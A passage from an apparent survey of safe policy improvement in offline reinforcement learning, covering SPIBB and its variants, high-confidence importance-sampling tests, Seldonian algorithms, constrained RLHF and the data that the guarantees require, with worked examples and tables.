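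Nadjahi and colleagues had also proved a theorem that doesn't need the assumption but applies only if, in every state, the new policy's actions have at least as high an average value as the baseline's, assuming the baseline makes all later choices. Soft-SPIBB meets this condition if it stops after one round of improvement, but not in general. In practice, the one-round version was no safer, and it performed worse when logs were large.

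Scholl and colleagues repair this theorem and build a method that satisfies it, Adv-Soft-SPIBB ("Adv" for advantageous). The repair concerns how the values are estimated. Nadjahi and colleagues had applied Hoeffding's inequality to values computed from the estimated model, but the inequality holds for averages of independent quantities, and those values are not such averages. Scholl and colleagues instead average the returns that the log shows after each visit to a pair. The new policy must stay within the budget and have the additional property under these averages. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is then no more than

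ε G_max / (1 − γ)

worse than the baseline from any starting state. G_max is a limit on the size of the return from a single run.

The proof starts by writing the gain over the baseline as a discounted sum, over the states the new policy visits, of how much better or worse its actions are than the baseline's. Each difference is an estimated part plus an error. The additional property ensures that the estimated part is never negative, and the budget limits the error to εG_max. Summing over all steps gives the factor 1/(1 − γ).

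The bound has two practical advantages over SPIBB's. The user knows the permitted loss before seeing any data, since it depends only on ε, G_max and γ. The error bounds also cover one average return per state-action pair instead of a distribution over next states, so the logarithm in them doesn't contain the factor 2^|S|. In the 25-cell grid with δ = 0.05, this reduces the logarithm from 25.6 to 8.3.

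The recorded returns have to be independent, but two visits to the same state-action pair within one episode have overlapping returns. The additional property also excludes some good policies. An action that improves the return only if the policy also changes later choices will look bad when the baseline makes those choices.

### Penalising values or restricting policies

Scholl and colleagues divide the methods into two groups. RaMDP and similar methods lower the estimated value of uncertain actions without restricting the policy. The SPIBB methods don't change the values but restrict how far the policy can move from the baseline. To compare the groups, Scholl and colleagues added two more methods that lower values. DUIPI (diagonal approximation of uncertainty incorporating policy iteration) estimates the variance of each action's value and subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation.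 R-MIN gives every state-action pair with N∧ samples or fewer the lowest value possible in any MDP with the same reward limits.

The experiments used Wet Chicken and random MDPs with a strong baseline and a second goal. In Wet Chicken, a boat on a 5×5 river earns more the closer it gets to a waterfall, but returns to the start if it goes over. The baseline tries to keep the boat in the middle of the river. It scores 29.8, compared with 20.7 for random actions and 43.1 for the optimal policy.

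Across 10,000 runs on each problem, the methods that lower values generally had the best means, especially with a lot of data. The methods that restrict the policy generally had the best 1%-CVaR, especially with little data. DUIPI was an exception. It had the best 1%-CVaR on the random MDPs when the logs were large, but did badly on Wet Chicken, apparently because it estimated the variances poorly there. Its original form sometimes chose actions that did not occur in the log, which Scholl and colleagues had to prevent.

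A penalty lowers the estimated value of a thinly sampled action, but chance can inflate the estimate by more than the penalty, and the planner may then take that action every time. A restriction limits how much probability the policy can move to such an action, whatever its estimated value, so one inflated estimate does limited damage. The restriction also limits improvement when a high estimate is correct, which lowers mean performance.

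Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB did best on both measures among the restricting methods. It counts only increases in an action's probability against the budget, much as the Π≤b variant lets SPIBB drop actions freely, and neither has a guarantee. The approximate version of Soft-SPIBB came next, slightly ahead of the repaired version, which has a valid theorem. The two original SPIBB methods came last in the group.

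So the methods with weaker theoretical support tended to perform better, although the repaired version lost little performance. Even the methods with valid theorems had no useful guarantee in these tests, because Scholl and colleagues tuned them for performance. For the soft methods they set δ = 1, which allows the guarantee to fail every time. They tested the guarantees in a separate experiment, described in the section on data requirements.

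The tuned settings also suggest that N∧ is easier to choose than a penalty. SPIBB's best N∧ was 10 on the random MDPs and 7 on Wet Chicken. RaMDP's best constant was 0.05 on the random MDPs and 2 on Wet Chicken, while Laroche and colleagues had chosen 0.003 for their grid. N∧ is a count, so it doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards and values, which a penalty has to match.

### Large state spaces

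SPIBB computes a policy for every state, including those the process will never visit, and its running time grows at least with the square of the number of states. Castellini, Bianchi and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Safe Policy Improvement via Monte Carlo Tree Search*, compute the policy only for the current state, at the moment when it is needed. Their method, MCTS-SPIBB, simulates many possible futures in the estimated model. At each simulated step it does the following:

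1. It draws at random whether to take a frozen action, using the baseline's total probability for the frozen actions in that state.
2. If the draw selects a frozen action, it picks one in proportion to the baseline's probabilities.
3. Otherwise it picks the free action with the highest average return so far, plus a bonus for actions that it has seldom tried.

Beyond the part of the tree built so far, the search picks free actions at random. After the last simulation, it gives all of the free probability to the free action with the highest average return in the current state. Castellini and colleagues prove that the resulting policy converges to SPIBB's as the number of simulations grows. After a finite number of simulations, the policy only approximates SPIBB's, and the safety theorem doesn't strictly cover it.

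They tested the method on a simulated network of machines in a ring. Machines fail at random, more often when a neighbour is down, and an operator can restart one at a time. A network of n machines has 2ⁿ states. Standard SPIBB could handle 10 machines, and a version that computes values faster could handle 12. The tree search still improved on the baseline with 35 machines, or about 34 billion states, and took around 12 seconds per decision with 4,000 simulations.

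The tree search solves the computing problem but not the shortage of data. With four machines, 98% of the actions in a state had enough samples on average. With 35 machines, only 4% did, or little more than one of the 36 actions, which leaves SPIBB almost nothing to choose between. Castellini and colleagues also used N∧ = 5, and with 2³⁵ states the logarithm in SPIBB's bound is about 24 billion, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The experiments are only weak evidence of safety, because each main safety result uses 20 logs and a "worst case" that averages the worst three.

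*Scaling Safe Policy Improvement* (Bianchi, Castellini and colleagues) adds a version of SPIBB with more scalable dynamic programming and tests both this version and the tree search on four problems. *Scalable Safe Policy Improvement for Factored Multi-Agent MDPs* (Bianchi, Zorzi and colleagues, 2024) extends the tree search to several decision-makers, such as a fleet of delivery drones. It uses the fact that each part of the state depends on only a few others, which also reduces the number of samples needed.

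### Recent extensions

*Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (2024) keeps SPIBB's count threshold but changes what happens below it. SPIBB copies the baseline's exact probabilities there, and these can be hard to obtain in a hospital, where the baseline may be the habits of many doctors. The decision-point method recommends changes only for state-action pairs with at least N∧ samples, and only where it is confident of an improvement. Everywhere else it explicitly defers to current practice. This produces a short list of changes that a clinician can review.

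*Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* keeps SPIBB's update and uses known relationships between transitions to learn more from each sample. Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025), in *Deep SPI*, prove similar results for agents that use neural networks and keep collecting data while they learn. They also restrict each new policy to a neighbourhood of the current one, but their method does not solve the problem of learning from a fixed log. SPIBB-DQN, the neural version by Laroche and colleagues, works from a fixed log, and a later section compares it with other deep methods.

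Galesloot and colleagues deal with a risk that SPIBB takes over from the baseline. If the baseline sometimes takes a dangerous action too rarely for the log to contain many samples of it, SPIBB has to keep taking it. They therefore combine SPIBB with a shield, which removes dangerous actions before the planner chooses:

1. Build an interval model from the log, as described earlier.
2. Mark some states as unsafe and others as targets.
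3. For each action, compute the probability of reaching a target without passing through an unsafe state. The calculation uses the worst model in the intervals and the safest possible later choices.
4. Remove the actions whose probability is too low.

On four benchmarks, the shield in most cases prevented unsafe policies and improved both average and worst-case performance, particularly with little data. It requires the user to know which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible. The shield also evaluates each action only by the risk from that point on, so the total risk over an episode can exceed the threshold if a policy takes several acceptable risks in a row.

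## Testing a candidate policy on held-out data

The methods described so far estimate a model of the environment, and their guarantees depend on the errors in that model. A held-out test provides a guarantee without a model. It uses one part of the log to choose a candidate policy and the rest to compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's performance. The service deploys the candidate only if the bound is above the baseline's performance, and otherwise keeps the baseline. Any method can supply the candidate, even the greedy planner, because the guarantee depends only on the test.

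### Reweighting recorded episodes

The test has to work out how the candidate would perform from episodes that the baseline generated. Importance sampling does this by weighting each episode by how much likelier the candidate makes it:

ρ̂(π) = (1/n) × Σ wᵢ Rᵢ, where wᵢ = the product over all steps t of π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_b(aₜ | sₜ)

Rᵢ is the return of episode i. The probability of an episode is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The transition probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel in the ratio and don't need to be known. The estimate is right on average if the baseline has a nonzero probability of taking any action the candidate might take. It doesn't rely on the Markov property, but it requires the baseline's exact action probabilities.

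In the three-setting service, both SPIBB and the exact method of Petrik and colleagues returned the policy that picks C with probability 0.99 and B with probability 0.01.

| Setting | Baseline | Candidate | Weight | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 1,260 |
| C | 0.39 | 0.99 | 2.54 | 936 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 27 |

The weighted successes add up to 2,403, and dividing by 3,000 episodes gives an estimate of 0.801.

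### Why long episodes are a problem

The weights in the table are small because each episode has only one step. In longer episodes, the weight is the product of the ratios at each step. Suppose the baseline chooses between two actions with equal probability at every step, and the candidate takes the first one 90% of the time. The weight averages 1, but the average squared weight grows by a factor of 0.9²/0.5 + 0.1²/0.5 = 1.64 per step, reaching about 20,000 after 20 steps. Estimating even the average weight with a standard error of 0.05 would then take about 8 million episodes. For a candidate closer to the baseline, which takes the first action 60% of the time, the factor is only 1.04 per step. The average squared weight is then 2.2 after 20 steps, but it still grows exponentially and reaches 50 after 100 steps.

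Importance sampling can only reweight whole episodes, whereas a model can combine the first stage of one episode with the second stage of another. In the ten-stage example from earlier, suppose the log contains 600 episodes that each pass through all ten stages, with a coin flip choosing between the two methods at every stage. Each method is then tried about 300 times at each stage, enough for a model to estimate every success rate fairly well. But on average only one episode in 1,024 uses the alternative method throughout, and importance sampling gives all others a weight of 0 when estimating the alternative policy's performance. More than half of such logs contain no matching episode, and for those logs the estimate would be 0.

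Researchers have therefore tried to use models again without relying on them completely. Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, extend the doubly robust estimator, which combines a model's predictions with importance weights. They report that the mean squared error of their estimates is often orders of magnitude lower than that of existing methods.

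### A bound that survives the long tail

A lower confidence bound has to allow for rare, enormous weights. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, demonstrate the difficulty on mountain car, a standard test problem in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. They limit episodes to 20 steps and scale returns to lie between 0 and 1. The candidate's probability for an action can be about 2.9 times the behaviour policy's, so a single weighted return could in theory exceed a billion. Among 100,000 simulated episodes, the largest was about 316 and the average was 0.191. The 95% lower bounds on the candidate's performance were:

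| Bound | Lower limit |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 |
| Anderson | 0.055 |
| Capped empirical Bernstein (new) | 0.154 |

The first two bounds depend on the largest possible value, so they are useless here. Anderson's bound depends on the largest observed value instead, but it tends to be loose when the distribution has no long tail, and it requires all episodes to come from one policy.

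The new bound caps every weighted return at a constant c before applying the empirical Bernstein inequality. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true performance. The penalty for extreme values then depends on c. A cap of about 100 worked best in this problem, because a lower one would discard too much of the average and a higher one would loosen the bound. Since c must not depend on the data used for the bound, Thomas and colleagues choose it with one-twentieth of the episodes and compute the bound from the rest.

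The second problem is choosing which of two classes of advertisement to show a website's visitors over 20 steps. The experiment used a simulator trained on data from a large company. The existing policy earned 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the new one 0.086, an improvement of about 12%. With data from 2 million visitors, the 95% lower bound for the new policy was 0.077, just enough to certify an improvement. With 5 million, it was 0.0803. The company's site had several hundred thousand visitors a day, so it could collect that much data in weeks, but few hospitals or factories could.

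### Choosing the candidate and then testing it

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) builds a complete method around this kind of bound. It puts a fifth of the episodes in a training set and the rest in a test set. The split is necessary because, by the union bound, the risk of accepting a bad policy can grow with each additional policy tested on the same data. *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (2025) also stresses that the bound applies only if the policy is independent of the test data, and trains the policy on a separate part of the log.

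The three-setting service illustrates how much we lose by splitting the data. The weighted returns range from 0 to 2.54, so Hoeffding's half-width is 2.54 times as large as for an ordinary success rate. For the table, we assume that the held-out episodes have the same success rates as the full log.

| Test data | Bound | Lower limit | Above 0.741? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,000 episodes | Hoeffding | 0.744 | Yes, but invalid |
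| 1,500 held-out episodes | Hoeffding | 0.721 | No |
| 2,400 held-out episodes | Hoeffding | 0.738 | No |
| 1,500 held-out episodes | Student's t | 0.751 | Yes, approximately valid |

The first result is invalid because the episodes used to test the policy were also used to choose it, by showing that C was better than A. Dividing δ between even two candidates would lower that limit to 0.738. With Hoeffding's inequality, the candidate would need about 2,700 held-out episodes to pass. The exact shared-model method needs no split because its intervals hold for every policy at once, and it guaranteed a gain of 0.011 from all 3,000 episodes. Importance sampling also adds noise, because the estimate rises if C happens to make up more than 39% of the test episodes, even when C's success rate is the same.

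The baseline's 0.741 is also an estimate. Thomas and colleagues treat such an estimate as a fixed target in their experiments, so their guarantee is relative to that number rather than the baseline's true performance. Bounding the gain itself, using (wᵢ − 1)Rᵢ for each episode, fixes this. In the service this quantity ranges from −1 to 1.54, which is the same width as the range of wᵢRᵢ, so the Hoeffding decisions in the table stay the same. *Policy Learning with Abstention* also bounds the gain directly, and divides δ among several candidates in case the first one fails.

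The search for a candidate policy should account for the test that follows. A policy can look best on the training data and still fail the test because its weights vary too much. Thomas and colleagues therefore use the training set to predict the lower bound each policy would get on the test set. They choose the policy with the highest estimated performance among those they expect to pass. If they expect none to pass, they choose the one with the highest predicted bound. When data is scarce, they also mix the candidate with the initial policy and choose the proportion by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the training set and checks the result on the rest.

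### Exact and approximate tests

Thomas and colleagues compare three ways of computing the bound:

- The capped bound above is valid for any distribution of weighted returns, so it gives a true guarantee if the environment doesn't change.
- Student's t-test assumes that the average of the weighted returns is normally distributed, which is only approximately true with a finite number of episodes.
- The bootstrap recomputes the average on 2,000 random resamples of the data and reads the bound from their distribution, with corrections for bias and skew. It is also approximate.

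An algorithm is called "safe" if it uses the capped bound and "semi-safe" if it uses the t-test or the bootstrap. In 100,000 trials computing 95% lower bounds on samples from a skewed gamma distribution, the capped bound never failed. The t-test failed less than 5% of the time with small samples and approached 5% with larger ones, while the bootstrap's error rate stayed around 5%.

This is reassuring for mildly skewed data, but importance weights can be far more skewed. The largest of 100,000 draws from that gamma distribution is typically about seven times the average. In the mountain car data above, the largest value was more than 1,600 times the average. A long upper tail usually makes a lower bound too cautious, because most samples miss the rare large values. But if the returns are penalties, the rare large values are losses, and missing them makes a policy look better than it is.

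The experiments used δ = 0.05. On mountain car, the algorithm using the exact bound never changed the policy with 50 episodes but could certify an improvement with 900, or 400 with cross-validation. The t-test needed less data than the exact bound, and the bootstrap needed the least. With 5,000 episodes, the algorithm found an optimal policy using any of the three.

A second set of experiments alternated between improving the policy and collecting new episodes with it. The bootstrap could certify improvements after as few as 50 episodes. Fewer than 0.6% of the policies accepted on mountain car were worse than the target, and there were no errors on a small grid or an advertising problem. But the advertising results come from only ten trials per variant, and even a 26% chance of error per trial would produce ten clean trials about 5% of the time. These experiments also tested later candidates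 on old test data that had already influenced which candidates came up. Thomas and colleagues argue that the resulting bias is small compared with how conservative the exact bound is, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

The risk of accepting a bad policy also accumulates over repeated updates. The original paper stated that the probability of accepting at least one bad policy in k rounds was at most 2δ. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected this to kδ, so the bound for ten rounds at δ = 0.05 is 50%. Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow*, instead calculate how many episodes are sufficient for each update to keep a safe policy safe with a chosen probability.

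A service may also check a single candidate repeatedly as its log grows. *The Certification Exponent* (2026) describes a test for this in terms of betting. An imaginary gambler starts with 1 and bets that the candidate is better than the baseline. If it isn't, the odds are fair or unfavourable, and the probability that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The service can therefore deploy the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 1/δ, however often it checks. The paper also derives a limit on how quickly any valid rule can certify an improvement, and gives a rule that comes close to this limit when δ is very small.

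Other methods accept an approximate guarantee to save data. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) combines the bootstrap with learned models because exact importance-sampling bounds can need prohibitive amounts of data. *Hi-CoLA* (2026) decides whether to deploy a policy for flex-route public transport. It learns a high-confidence lower bound on performance from real operations data and looks for the policy that maximises that bound.

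### Algorithms that may refuse to answer

If the candidate fails its test, the method of Thomas and colleagues returns "no solution found". Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, make this refusal part of a general framework. They call an algorithm Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels, if it satisfies

P( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

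Here D is the random dataset, a(D) is what the algorithm returns, and g measures undesirable behaviour. Setting g to the baseline's performance minus the new policy's gives the frequentist version of the safe policy improvement guarantee with ζ = 0. The user can also choose a different g, such as the increase in dangerous episodes, and keep the ordinary reward as the goal. "No solution found" counts as acceptable by definition, which makes sense only if the service has an acceptable fallback.

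The framework also applies outside reinforcement learning. In one test, Thomas and colleagues predicted the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students while requiring the average errors for men and women to differ by at most 0.05. Standard methods overpredicted men's grades and underpredicted women's, but the Seldonian versions did not.

Their reinforcement learning example adjusts insulin doses for a simulated adult with type 1 diabetes. Two parameters determine the dose before a meal. The initial policy draws both at random each day from ranges set by a physician, and the algorithm considers 27 smaller ranges, each covering a quarter of the original. This design avoids the product of ratios over time. The weighted estimate for a smaller range is the average over the days whose parameters fell inside it.

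The constraint is that a measure of low blood sugar must not get worse, with δ = 0.05. With so few candidates, the algorithm uses all the data to test each one and divides δ among the tests instead of splitting the log. It accepts a range only if its lower limit is above the upper limit for the initial policy. In 200 trials, it never made low blood sugar worse. It sometimes found an improvement after a month of data and always did after about five months. The same algorithm without the constraint often made low blood sugar worse when it had little data, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar. It needed about 75 days of data to be safe in roughly 95% of trials, and the constrained version began to return new policies frequently at about the same point.

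The paper's main text calls this algorithm Seldonian, but the supplement classifies it as "quasi-Seldonian" because it uses a t-test. The constraint did not cover high blood sugar, and both algorithms increased the time the simulated patient spent with it.

### Language models

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, use the Seldonian framework to train language models on human preferences. One learned model scores a response's helpfulness, and another, the cost model, scores its harmfulness. Training maximises helpfulness subject to a limit τ on the average cost. The method then uses held-out data to compute a 90% upper confidence bound on the average cost, and returns the trained model only if this bound is at most τ.

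This test is much easier than testing a policy on logged data. The held-out data consists of prompts, so the new model can generate its own responses and the cost model can score them. The test therefore doesn't need importance weights, which produce a long tail when multiplied together.

With a small model, a training set of 1,000 prompts and τ = 0, Chittepu and colleagues found no failures in 30 trials. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 independent trials would all succeed only about 4% of the time. But every candidate passed the held-out test, so the result would have been the same without it. In one run at each of five limits, the method met all five. Safe RLHF, an earlier method without a guarantee, exceeded the two strictest. When GPT-4 compared the two methods' responses to 100 prompts, it judged the new method's response more harmless on 46 and less harmless on 29, with 25 ties.

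The certificate covers the cost model's average score, which differs from harmlessness as people understand it. Many harmless responses can offset a few very harmful ones in that average. Chittepu and colleagues train the cost model only on which of two responses is more harmful. Adding the same constant to every score leaves that training objective unchanged, so the objective doesn't make 0 the boundary between harmful and harmless. Safe RLHF, by contrast, adds terms that push the scores of harmful and harmless responses apart. The theorem also relies on the t-test's normality assumption and on future prompts resembling the test prompts.

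*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) applies a similar test to a simpler decision, the choice of N in best-of-N sampling, where a language model writes N responses and a scoring model picks the best. The method keeps N = 1 unless a lower bound on the gain from a larger N is positive. It adjusts the bounds so that they hold for all the values of N under consideration. Its no-harm guarantee is asymptotic, meaning it holds in the limit of large samples.

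### Certifying the training data

Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, certify the data that a policy learns from instead of the policy. They consider logs with no recorded safety costs, where a person can still say which of two short clips looks safer and whether a whole episode exceeded a safety budget. Their method works as follows:

1. Learn a safety score from the clip comparisons and rank all recorded episodes by it.
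2. Label 200 randomly chosen episodes as within or over budget.
3. Test whether at most 25% of the top-ranked 15% of episodes are over budget, allowing a 10% chance of error. About 30 of the labelled episodes fall in this group, and it passes if no more than about four of them are over budget.
4. If the group passes, test larger groups in a fixed order and stop at the first failure.
5. Train a policy to imitate the largest group that passed.

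The fixed order lets every test use the full 10% error probability, because the procedure can only go wrong by passing the first group that really contains too many unsafe episodes. The test is exact and makes no assumption about how costs are distributed. If the first group fails, the method trains on a cautious selection and reports that it has no certificate.

On 15 simulated robot tasks, the method issued a certificate for 4, while the trained policies stayed within budget on 12. The certificate is often stricter than necessary because it counts an episode that exceeds the budget by a single unit as fully unsafe. It can also be too weak. On a swimming task, only 14.5% of the selected episodes exceeded the budget, but the policy trained on them had an average cost of 59 against a budget of 20. Haroon and Fleming had to run the policies to certify them directly, and a bound on average cost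 then certified the policies for 10 of the 15 tasks on every training run.

Certified data can also help other learning methods. The constrained decision transformer, which normally uses a recorded cost for every step, exceeded the budget by nearly 50% on two navigation tasks when trained on all the data. It stayed within budget in all 36 runs when trained on the certified selections from the four tasks.

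Haroon and Fleming redrew the 200 labels thousands of times to check the error rate. For every task and sample size, the procedure issued a false certificate in at most 7.8% of draws, below the permitted 10%. On one task it issued a certificate in fewer than 1% of draws, but all of those certificates were false. The guarantee still holds, because it limits false certificates as a share of all draws rather than of certificates issued. The same is true of held-out tests for policies. If a company tests 100 candidates at δ = 0.05 and all are worse than its baseline, up to five will pass on average, all of them mistakenly. Haroon and Fleming therefore also estimate how often the procedure would issue a certificate. The share of certificates that are false is at most δ divided by that rate, so with δ = 0.1 and a certificate in half of all draws, at most 20% would be false.

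## How much data the guarantees need

SPIBB copies the baseline wherever a state-action pair has fewer than N∧ samples, and its theorem limits the possible loss ζ for any choice of N∧. Anyone who wants a particular ζ can therefore solve the theorem for N∧. The estimated gain is unknown before planning, so Wienhöft and colleagues set it to zero, its lowest possible value, and obtain

N∧ = 32 V_max² / ( ζ² (1 − γ)² ) × ln( 2|S||A| 2^|S| / δ )

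For the 25-cell grid with four moves, take V_max = 1, γ = 0.95 and ζ = δ = 0.1. The fraction is then 1.28 million and the logarithm is 24.9, so a pair needs about 32 million samples before the policy may change there. A log that covered all 100 pairs evenly would need 3.2 billion transitions. Changing one setting at a time has these effects:

| Change | N∧ |
|---|---|
| None | 32 million |
| δ from 0.1 to 0.01 | 35 million |
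| Actions from 4 to 8 | 33 million |
| States from 25 to 100 | 100 million |
| ζ from 0.1 to 0.05 | 128 million |
| γ from 0.95 to 0.99 | 800 million |

Raising the confidence level takes much less extra data than tightening the precision. The discount factor matters most because an error in one transition can cause losses at every later step. The last row keeps V_max at 1. If the limit applies to each reward instead, V_max can grow as 1/(1 − γ), and for a fixed ζ the count grows as 1/(1 − γ)⁴. Even so, Laroche and colleagues point out that for a fixed V_max their bound on the loss grows only linearly with the planning horizon 1/(1 − γ).

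Counting the estimated gain over the baseline reduces the data needed only slightly. The largest possible gain on Laroche and colleagues' grid is 0.2. Even with an estimated gain that large, guaranteeing no loss would take about 8 million samples per state-action pair.

### What a tuned threshold still guarantees

Most published experiments use thresholds between 5 and 20. The theorem still holds at N∧ = 20, but its error term on the grid is 126, while returns there lie between 0 and 1. Giving up all confidence (δ = 1) only reduces the error term to 120.

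This leaves a rule of thumb, which is to change the policy only where there is some data, and a good record on benchmarks. That record depends on how researchers chose the threshold. Laroche and colleagues compared thresholds on 100,000 simulated logs. In *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping in Factored Environments*, Simão and Spaan (2019) searched for the lowest threshold that kept the algorithm safe on each test problem. A hospital with one log and no simulator can do neither. It can use a threshold from the benchmarks and hope that its problem is similar, or it can test SPIBB's policy on held-out data.

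### Splitting transitions into two-way steps

Most of the logarithm comes from the factor 2^|S|, which Wienhöft and colleagues remove by rewriting the model so that every step has at most two outcomes. In Laroche and colleagues' grid, a move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.75, to the left or right with probability 0.10 each, and backwards with probability 0.05. The rewritten model reaches the same four cells through a chain:

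1. The move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.75. Otherwise the process enters an auxiliary state.
2. From there it goes left with probability 0.10/0.25 = 0.4. Otherwise it enters a second auxiliary state.
3. From there it goes right with probability 0.10/0.15 = 0.67 and backwards with probability 0.33.

The chance of going backwards is 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.33 = 0.05, as before. The auxiliary states involve no choice, no reward and no discounting, so every policy keeps its performance. Splitting the log in the same way turns 1,000 recorded moves into 1,000 samples of the first step, about 250 of the second and about 150 of the third, but adds no information.

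With two outcomes per step, 2^|S| becomes 2² = 4. The auxiliary states raise the number of states to at most |S|²|A|, but this number appears only inside the logarithm, which becomes ln(8|S|²|A|²/δ). The rewriting is only part of the proof, so a user runs ordinary SPIBB with the smaller threshold.

Wienhöft and colleagues' second bound replaces the L1 inequality with the beta posterior for a two-way step. The posterior interval is widest when the samples split evenly between the outcomes, so they use that width for every pair. No closed formula gives N∧ in this case, but a computer can search for the smallest whole number that works. With four actions and the other settings as before, the three bounds require:

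| States | SPIBB | Two-successor bound | Beta bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 32 million | 17 million | 12 million |
| 100 | 100 million | 21 million | 16 million |
| 1,000 | 900 million | 27 million | 22 million |

The two new data requirements grow only logarithmically with the number of states. Wienhöft and colleagues say the reduction is a factor of 10 for around 100 states, but their formulas give a factor of about 5. The original bound is better only for models with few states and many actions.

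However, the proof appears to have a gap. It applies the L1 inequality only to the first two-way step, which has at least N∧ samples, and treats the later steps as frozen. This makes the later steps part of the stretch that follows a free choice. That stretch can end in any of |S| states, so the inequality for two outcomes doesn't cover it. For an action that leads to 1,000 states with equal probability, the average L1 error is about four times the radius used in the proof. The theorem may still be true, because errors on many next states partly cancel in an average return.

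Since the new thresholds are still in the millions, Wienhöft and colleagues tested them indirectly. They picked a small threshold for SPIBB, computed the loss ζ it implies, and reran SPIBB with the lower thresholds that imply the same ζ under the new bounds. At δ = 0.1, the two-successor bound roughly halves the threshold on the 25-state grid and divides it by about 14 on Resource Gathering, a task with 376 states. Over 1,000 runs for each log size, the lower thresholds led to improvements with less data on both tasks and on Wet Chicken. On the grid, the beta version began to beat the baseline with about half as much data as SPIBB needed.

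These gains provide little evidence about the guarantee, because the algorithm is SPIBB with a lower N∧, which a user who tunes N∧ anyway could have chosen without a theorem.

### Bounds and results on Wet Chicken

Scholl and colleagues tested the guarantees more directly by returning to Wet Chicken, the river task with 25 states and five actions, with settings that made the bounds meaningful. The baseline acts at random 20% of the time and scores 29.5. They allowed a loss of at most 8, which guarantees a score of at least 21.5, and required the bounds to hold in at least 99% of runs.

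They left SPIBB out because, by their calculation, guaranteeing a loss of at most 8 requires a threshold of N∧ = 1,832,114. That number corresponds to δ = 0.95, but at their stated δ of 0.05 the formula gives about 2.07 million. With either threshold, SPIBB would return the baseline for any log of realistic size.

For Adv-Soft-SPIBB, whose permitted loss is εG_max/(1 − γ), a budget of ε = 0.01 gives the required 8, since G_max is 40 here. Scholl and colleagues ran it with Hoeffding's error bounds and with Maurer and Pontil's. They also ran DUIPI, whose lower bound depends on the log. The table shows the 1%-CVaR over 10,000 runs beside the guaranteed score:

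| Steps in the log | Adv-Soft-SPIBB, Hoeffding | Adv-Soft-SPIBB, Maurer–Pontil | Guaranteed for both | DUIPI | DUIPI's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 21.5 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| 10,000 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 21.5 | 29.7 | 26.5 |
| 50,000 | 30.1 | 30.3 | 21.5 | 29.7 | 28.2 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 21.5 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 500,000 | 31.4 | 33.7 | 21.5 | 37.7 | 37.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 21.5 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

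A guaranteed score of 21.5 is only slightly better than the 20.7 scored by acting at random. The bounds held in every run, though they only had to hold in 99% of runs, which suggests they are loose.

More data lets Adv-Soft-SPIBB change the policy more but doesn't raise its guarantee, because ε sets how far below the baseline the guarantee lies. With a million steps, the average state-action pair has 8,000 samples, and the Hoeffding version can move only about 10% of the probability from one action to another when both have that many samples. Halving ε raises the guaranteed score to 25.5 but reduces the 1%-CVaR at a million steps to 30.9 with Hoeffding's bounds and 33.2 with Maurer and Pontil's. Lowering δ to 0.001 reduces the CVaR much less, to 31.9 and 34.9 respectively.

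DUIPI is the only method here that could guarantee an improvement, with a bound of 37.2 at 500,000 steps. With 50,000 steps or fewer, it returned the baseline without its random actions. Its bound is also less rigorous than the others because DUIPI approximates how errors spread through the model, ignores correlations between them, and assumes that action values are normally distributed. Those approximations worked well here with large logs, although DUIPI did poorly in the earlier experiment on the same river.

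### What known structure saves

All of these counts treat every state-action pair as a separate unknown, though the pairs are often related. Simão and Spaan give the example of a controller for three rooms in a row. The first room shares a wall only with the second, so its next temperature doesn't depend on the third room's. To predict it, the planner can pool all samples in which the first two rooms had the same temperatures, regardless of the third room's state.

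A model like this is called factored. Its state consists of several variables, and the next value of each depends on only a few others. Simão and Spaan's version of SPIBB counts samples for each component, meaning one variable's next-value distribution in one relevant situation. A pair is free only if all its components have enough samples. For variable i, enough means

m_i = ( 2|X|² / ε² ) × ln( |Q| 2^d_i / δ )

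where |X| is the number of variables, |Q| the number of components and d_i the number of values that variable i can take. In this formula, ε is the permitted L1 error of the whole transition. The exponent is now the number of values of one variable, which may be just 2. In return, the formula gains a factor |X|², because the errors of the variables can add up and each must therefore be smaller.

One of their test problems is the ring of machines described earlier, here with eight machines. It has 256 states and nine actions, so 2,304 state-action pairs. If a machine's next status depends on its own status, its two neighbours' and whether the operator restarts it, each machine has 16 components. At δ = 0.1, the formula requires about three times as many samples per component as the ordinary bound requires per pair. But if the log covers all pairs evenly, even the rarest component occurs in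 one transition out of 72, compared with one in 2,304 for a pair. Overall, the formula therefore requires about one-eleventh as many transitions as the ordinary bound.

Simão and Spaan's experiments used tuned thresholds of 10 to 50. On Taxi, a task with 500 states in which a taxi fetches and delivers a passenger, factored SPIBB improved on the baseline with 20 recorded episodes, while ordinary SPIBB needed 50. The results over 1,000 repetitions with 50 episodes were:

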